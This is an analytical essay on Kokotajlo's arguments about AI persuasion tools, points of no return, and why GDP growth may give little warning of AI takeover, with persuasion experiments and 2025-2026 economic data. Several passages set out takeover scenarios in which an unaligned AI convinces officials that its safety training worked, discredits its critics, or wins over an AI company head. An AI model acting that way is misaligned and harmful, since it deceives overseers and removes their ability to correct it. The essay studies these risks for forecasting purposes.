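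Small improvements could matter. Kokotajlo gives the example of an analyzer that makes an idea spread 10% more in each round of sharing. If that advantage held for 25 rounds, the idea would reach almost 11 times as many people as an otherwise equal rival. But rivals could adopt the same tools, and audiences could learn to resist them, so the advantage might not last that long.

Kokotajlo is most concerned about ideologies. Their followers would use persuasion tools to convert outsiders and to strengthen one another's faith. Large ideologies have more money and data, so they would have better tools and grow further. He expects this to leave fewer ideologies, each more powerful and more united. A commenter suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would also damage reasoned debate. Kokotajlo agreed that he might have been wrong to emphasise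 the number.

Kokotajlo thinks the tools will improve gradually and that defences will improve too, so society's ability to reason together will decline, but not massively. He gives a 5% chance that the problem is more important than AI alignment, and doubts that his readers can do much to prevent it. He still wants them to study it, because a society that reasons badly will be slower to notice and solve the problems that AI creates.

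One objection to the post's subtitle, *AI takeover without AGI or agency?*, was that persuasion tools might help some humans gain power over others, or make a catastrophe more likely, but an AI with no goals has no reason to take over. Kokotajlo conceded that the subtitle was a mistake, but still thought some cases could count as a takeover. He imagined people who program a persuasion tool to promote making paperclips and try it on themselves as a joke. It works, so they keep using it and set out to conquer the world for paperclips. Humans do all the planning and fighting, but an AI keeps them loyal to an inhuman goal. He called this example super unrealistic, and thought people would be far more likely to use such tools to become stricter believers in their existing ideologies. That could be very harmful, but calling it an AI takeover would be a stretch, because humans would have chosen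 the ideology.

Another commenter thought the underlying issue was competition between values, and that AI was only one influence on it. Some values are easier to spread than others, and any large change in how people argue, including better education, will change which ones win. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought persuasion tools deserved special attention because they make ideologies harder to abandon and favour whoever controls the technology platforms. Technology might also change too quickly for people to adapt. His argument is therefore more about a point of no return than a takeover, since bad public reasoning could stop people from restraining AI even if no AI had gained control.

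### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI has since become better than expert humans at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the results in percentage points. The first column of figures shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat with an AI.

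| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by 7p.

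The AI's advantage came mainly from how fast it could supply information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. This counts against the hope that truth will win if every side has powerful persuasion software, which Kokotajlo considered but thought improbable.

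These results support his prediction that persuasion would improve a great deal, but they give little support to his account of how. He expected AI to find the right approach for each kind of person. But *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Including more facts and training the models to persuade both helped.

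When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, nor could they detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to the chatbots that Kokotajlo feared. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation moved it by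 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The difference suggests that an AI can change people's minds only if they are paying attention to the subject, and a chatbot cannot force its users to argue about politics. Simon also thinks attention will limit AI persuasion more than skill will. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI can win over a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one.

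A shift of 1 point might still decide a close election if every popular chatbot pushed the same way and the effect lasted. The experiment did not test this, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. It also did not test the use Kokotajlo thought most likely, in which believers strengthen their own convictions. That might be easier, since the audience is willing and comes back.

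In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. But some campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the US midterm elections of November 2026, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

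An AI that wanted power might not need to persuade the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, suggests that it could support several ambitious humans and then concentrate on whichever made progress, or win over the head of an AI company. One commenter asked what an AI would do with that power if it still needed humans to run the economy. Another answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the production of robots and take over later. Convincing everyone would be a PONR in Kokotajlo's sense, since humans would still be in charge but would no longer be trying to prevent a takeover. But the experiments measured small changes of opinion among paid volunteers, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI could recruit a politician or a chief executive.

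### A story that stops in 2026

*What 2026 looks like* describes how public reasoning might decay year by year. Kokotajlo wrote an entry for 2022, then wrote each later entry as if the earlier ones had come true. He made up many details to keep the story concrete and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

In the story, chatbots cause great excitement in 2023 and some disappointment in 2024, while governments, campaigns and media companies train AI to push people towards chosen opinions. By 2026, AI assistants do valuable work. The internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Many Western governments are paralysed because this environment produced their politicians. Chatbots talk fluently about their feelings and desires, but they say whatever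 their training rewards, so nobody can show what they really want, if anything. The story describes a society that would struggle to respond to a point of no return, though it never identifies one.

Collier (2026) went through the forecast with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table compares some of the forecast's predictions with what happened, based on that interview and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

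| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The United States and China are in a full chip battle, with export controls, in 2024 | Right, but the predicted date was too late: US controls began in late 2022 |
| In 2024, nobody trains substantially bigger models and the chip shortage eases | Wrong: companies trained some bigger models and the shortage grew worse |
| In 2025, AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and this leads to useful assistants | Mostly wrong: an AI called Cicero played well in 2022, but useful agents came from training on tasks such as coding and web research |
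| In 2025, developers focus on running models for longer and combining them in "bureaucracies" | Right: models now reason at length before answering, and agents direct other agents |
| In 2026, AI assistants do serious work and hundreds of millions of people regularly use chatbots | Right, though Kokotajlo thinks his figure was too low |
| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship have divided the internet | Largely wrong |

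In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader also graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The reader judged 19 totally correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 totally wrong. The share of totally correct predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact score means little. The record is still impressive for a story that Kokotajlo published more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

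The forecast's successes are mostly about what AI can do and how much people will pay for it. Its largest failure is about propaganda, which made the story's society lose its ability to reason. The forecast is therefore good evidence of Kokotajlo's judgement about AI progress, but much weaker evidence that persuasion tools will cause a PONR. Its accurate parts fit better with his example of AI that becomes too profitable to restrain.

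Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda. He had expected technology companies to keep using moderation to favour the left, and the right to build a separate internet in response. Instead, many companies backed away from this, and some began to support Donald Trump. He is still very uncertain, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. He thinks the effect of propaganda could be negligible, or as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. The second possibility is hard to rule out, but it is a poor reason to keep the original forecast, because the open division of the internet he predicted would have been easy to see.

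Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story until AI transformed the world, but he found takeover difficult to write about and left unfinished the 2027 entry in which it happened. He and his co-authors later used a very similar method to write *AI 2027* (2025), which starts from the AI of 2025 and continues through a takeover.

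## Would economic growth give warning of a takeover?

If people might fail to recognise a point of no return (PONR), a public measure that changed beforehand would help them. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that economic growth would be a poor one, even though governments publish figures for it every few months and many people expect advanced AI to raise it. He thinks a PONR could well come years before gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, starts to grow faster than usual.

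### Growth as a measure of AI

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. The economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, she told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She wanted a definition that captured the size of AI's impact and left open whether one program or many would cause it. Her full definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so it describes what AI could do to the economy, which may be much more than it has done so far.

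Christiano defines the speed of takeoff by economic growth. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, no such four-year doubling comes first. Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and Kokotajlo at about 85%.

All these thresholds are far above present growth, which the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) estimated at 3.3% for 2025.

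| | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| World economy in 2025 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| What Kokotajlo would call a noticeable acceleration | 9% | 8 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Some people also use past growth to predict when transformative AI will arrive. David Roodman fitted a model to thousands of years of estimated world output, and in its median projection, output reaches infinity in 2047. Kokotajlo calculated that growth on this path would be fast enough to meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI by about 2037. He thought Roodman would agree that this was not a forecast of AI. Faster growth would be an effect of AI progress, so Kokotajlo compared the method to predicting how much fossil fuel people will burn by extrapolating global temperatures.

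The extrapolation itself is also weak. A comment in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that growth rates are far below four times those of 1880, despite the large rise in population since then. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel finds that estimating a key parameter from more recent data may stop a model of accelerating growth from predicting acceleration.

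Kokotajlo also objects to treating ordinary economic growth as evidence that transformative AI is far away. Some people had told him that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must also see nearly a 50% chance of 8% world economic growth by 2025, because progress is usually continuous.

### Two effects of AI progress

Kokotajlo's main argument is that faster growth and a point of no return are separate effects of AI progress. Each happens some time after AI gains the abilities needed to cause it.

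Suppose, using invented dates, that AI able to do most jobs arrives in 2032, but companies need six years to redesign their products and build enough robots and factories. Growth then accelerates in 2038. If AI able to outmanoeuvre its political opponents arrives in 2034 and needs only a year to succeed, the point of no return comes in 2035, three years before growth accelerates. If that AI arrives in 2040 instead, growth accelerates first. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time must show that they require similar abilities and have similar delays.

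This supports his claim that growth is an unreliable guide, but it does not favour either order of the point of no return and faster growth. In the post, he calls it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return would come first. In a later review, he wrote that it probably would, and that most AI risk comes from such cases. That stronger claim depends on the scenarios he offers.

In one scenario, a political faction uses AI to gain power before AI transforms the economy, because new abilities tend to appear first in expensive systems. AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces to transform the economy, but a faction might get good value from a single brilliant AI adviser that cost a million dollars a day.

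In another scenario, an unaligned AI neutralises its opposition without ruling anything. Kokotajlo described that opposition in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". The AI would only have to convince the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Many powerful people would probably be saying so already. This would be much easier than transforming the world economy, but it depends on the opposition staying small. Christiano expects weaker AI to have alarmed almost everyone before an AI that powerful exists.

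In a cold war between superpowers, governments might also keep most of the best AI research secret, so the world economy would not grow as fast as it could. Christiano's objection that secrecy costs a company revenue applies less to governments, which can rely on taxes and might value military advantage more than growth.

Kokotajlo later added a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which regulation keeps AI from transforming the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this at length. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so AI that could design one in an hour would make little difference. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

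Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before a point of no return. He argued that AI products would take far less time to develop than past products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better AI existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Christiano's argument is most convincing for software, which a company can deliver to all its customers at once, while robots, factories and power stations would take longer to deploy.

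Matthew Barnett supported Kokotajlo's view by quoting an economics textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They write that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer, may at first reduce output and productivity because businesses must reorganise at great cost to use them. Kokotajlo called this "an excellent point". It is a good reason to expect growth to lag behind AI's abilities, but a takeover would be delayed too if the AI first needed robots and factories of its own. This second delay does not arise in the scenario where the AI merely neutralises its opponents.

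### European expansion and growth before 1700

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the rise of the European empires. World output in 1700 still seems to have been on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth became much faster only around 1850. Yet by 1700 European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the world had passed something like a point of no return by then. If AI takeoff resembles a faster Industrial Revolution, he expects events comparable to those conquests before growth noticeably accelerates.

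The date of 1700 is debatable, given the European defeats in Africa and Asia and Japan's continued independence.

A commenter on another copy of the post questioned the growth figures instead, citing annual population growth rates to argue that Europe was already growing unusually fast by 1700. The commenter was probably Christiano, since Kokotajlo later wrote that he took seriously an objection Christiano had raised to the precedent.

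| Period | UK | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world economy would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than gross world product, since growth should accelerate there first. But he said he had chosen 1700 because that was when an observer could first have seen growth speeding up, and the point of no return had already passed by then. In modern terms, the commenter said, US output would double in 15 years and then again in seven, and an observer would be sure that a new era had begun only at the end of the second doubling. The commenter would not find that surprising, and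 wondered whether they really disagreed.

Kokotajlo still thought economic growth and a point of no return could occur far apart in time, but he conceded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence for this than he had believed.

Kokotajlo may have conceded too much, because the figures for Spain support his case. Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, yet its population grew only slightly faster after 1500 than before. Growth sped up most in Britain, which had no part in those conquests, so someone watching for the fastest-growing country would have missed Spain.

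None of these numbers is strong evidence, however. Population is only a rough substitute for output, and Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, warns that a standard source of population estimates includes many that are little more than guesses.

### Five features of a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo proposes to define slow takeoff by the conditions that people care about. A takeoff is slower the more it has five features in the period before the first major PONR that AI could cause:

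- Warning shots: AI systems cause smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
- Heterogeneity: the important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being versions of one model.
- Risk awareness: many more people are very worried about AI.
- Multipolarity: many projects share in AI progress.
- Craziness: important events happen fast, and new technologies have changed the strategic situation in unexpected ways.

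A commenter suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that the most influential people are not surprised when AI gains a transformative ability. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered combining it with warning shots and risk awareness. Craziness seems different from the other features, which would mostly help people respond, because a world full of strange and rapid events might make responding harder.

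Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which his definition of takeoff speed and Christiano's lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, companies need years to deploy new AI, many projects compete, there are plenty of warning shots, and everyone is alarmed. Even so, an AGI neutralises its opposition before the economy accelerates. Research then speeds up so much that annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fast by Christiano's.

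In the second scenario, a government and a leading technology company take over all the major computing centres in the country and build a human-level AGI. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than humans at recognising and handling objects, but better at science, poetry and predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralises its opposition. But its price, a shortage of computing power and remaining restrictions on its use slow its effect on the economy. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition even though the point of no return comes early and with little warning.

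If that AGI thought at human speed, running one copy continuously would cost about $88 million a year. No company would replace an office worker with it, but a government could afford several as strategists. The scenario depends on the price staying high. If the price fell tenfold each year, the AGI would cost $10 an hour after three years, and the economy might change soon after the point of no return.

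*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the simpler problem that AI could improve steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until just before it became transformative. One reply to the post defends Christiano's test with an example in which AI can fully substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this more than doubles world output, so the takeoff counts as slow.

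The answer depends heavily on AI output tripling each year. If it grew tenfold each year instead, by the same arithmetic the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans. World output would have risen by only about 12% in the previous four years, apart from ordinary growth. The same smooth progress would then count as a fast takeoff, and the growth figures would give much less warning.

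Kokotajlo's definition also has a practical weakness, because no standard statistic measures the level of craziness. He admits that it lacks precise criteria, but would rather work to make the right definition precise than use a precise definition of the wrong thing. That is a reasonable way to choose a definition, but the result is less useful to someone who wants to know whether time is running out.

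Someone replying to *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggested looking for other economic measures, and asked which ones would have shown computers replacing typists. Kokotajlo thought the share prices of AI companies would be a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a very good one.

Tom Davidson uses a more direct measure. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he asks how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. His model estimates about three years. Slow deployment does not distort this measure, because it tracks what AI can do rather than how much it is used, but somebody must judge which jobs an AI could do before it does them. The measure could also miss a point of no return caused by AI that was very good at politics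 but could do few other jobs.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

World growth has barely changed. In the *World Economic Outlook, April 2026*, the IMF projected growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, assuming that the war did not spread or last long. Its July 2026 update described growth as steady but uneven, with demand for AI helping countries that supply the technology and the war hurting those that import energy.

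The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). But quarterly rates since the start of 2025 have ranged from 0.1% to 4.3%, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The first official estimate for the same quarter, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), was 3.4%. Anyone using GDP as an alarm would need to wait several quarters to tell a real acceleration from ordinary variation and later corrections.

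AI's measured contribution to growth so far comes largely from the money spent building it. According to the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4% and spending on software by 9.6% (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Home building fell by 3.3% as data centres displaced it. AI investment contributed less to US GDP than the amount spent, according to Econbrowser, because companies imported much of the equipment. Those imports still count towards GWP, since some other country produced them. But Cotra and Christiano had in mind growth that would come mainly from AI doing useful work, not from spending on data centres.

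GDP may also understate that work. Statisticians give little weight to goods that have become very cheap, so if AI made some services almost free, measured growth would depend mostly on whatever AI had not yet changed. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post noted that an AI's own projects might involve no payments, and so would not appear in GDP. Kokotajlo agreed and said he could have made a whole category of such arguments.

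AI can now out-persuade expert humans and does serious paid work, while world growth remains about a third of the 9% that Kokotajlo would call noticeable. This supports his claim that AI can gain important abilities well before gross world product responds. It is not evidence that a point of no return will come before growth accelerates, because it doesn't show how long an AI would need to neutralise its opponents. Slow adoption might even give people more time to discover and respond to failures.

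The figures make it harder to expect both a slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, and transformative AI within a few years. The people who told Kokotajlo to expect 8% growth by 2025 should now think transformative AI by 2032 is less likely than they did. Kokotajlo instead concludes that growth will come late and suddenly. If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2030, a slow takeoff would require output to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If output grew by about 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years.
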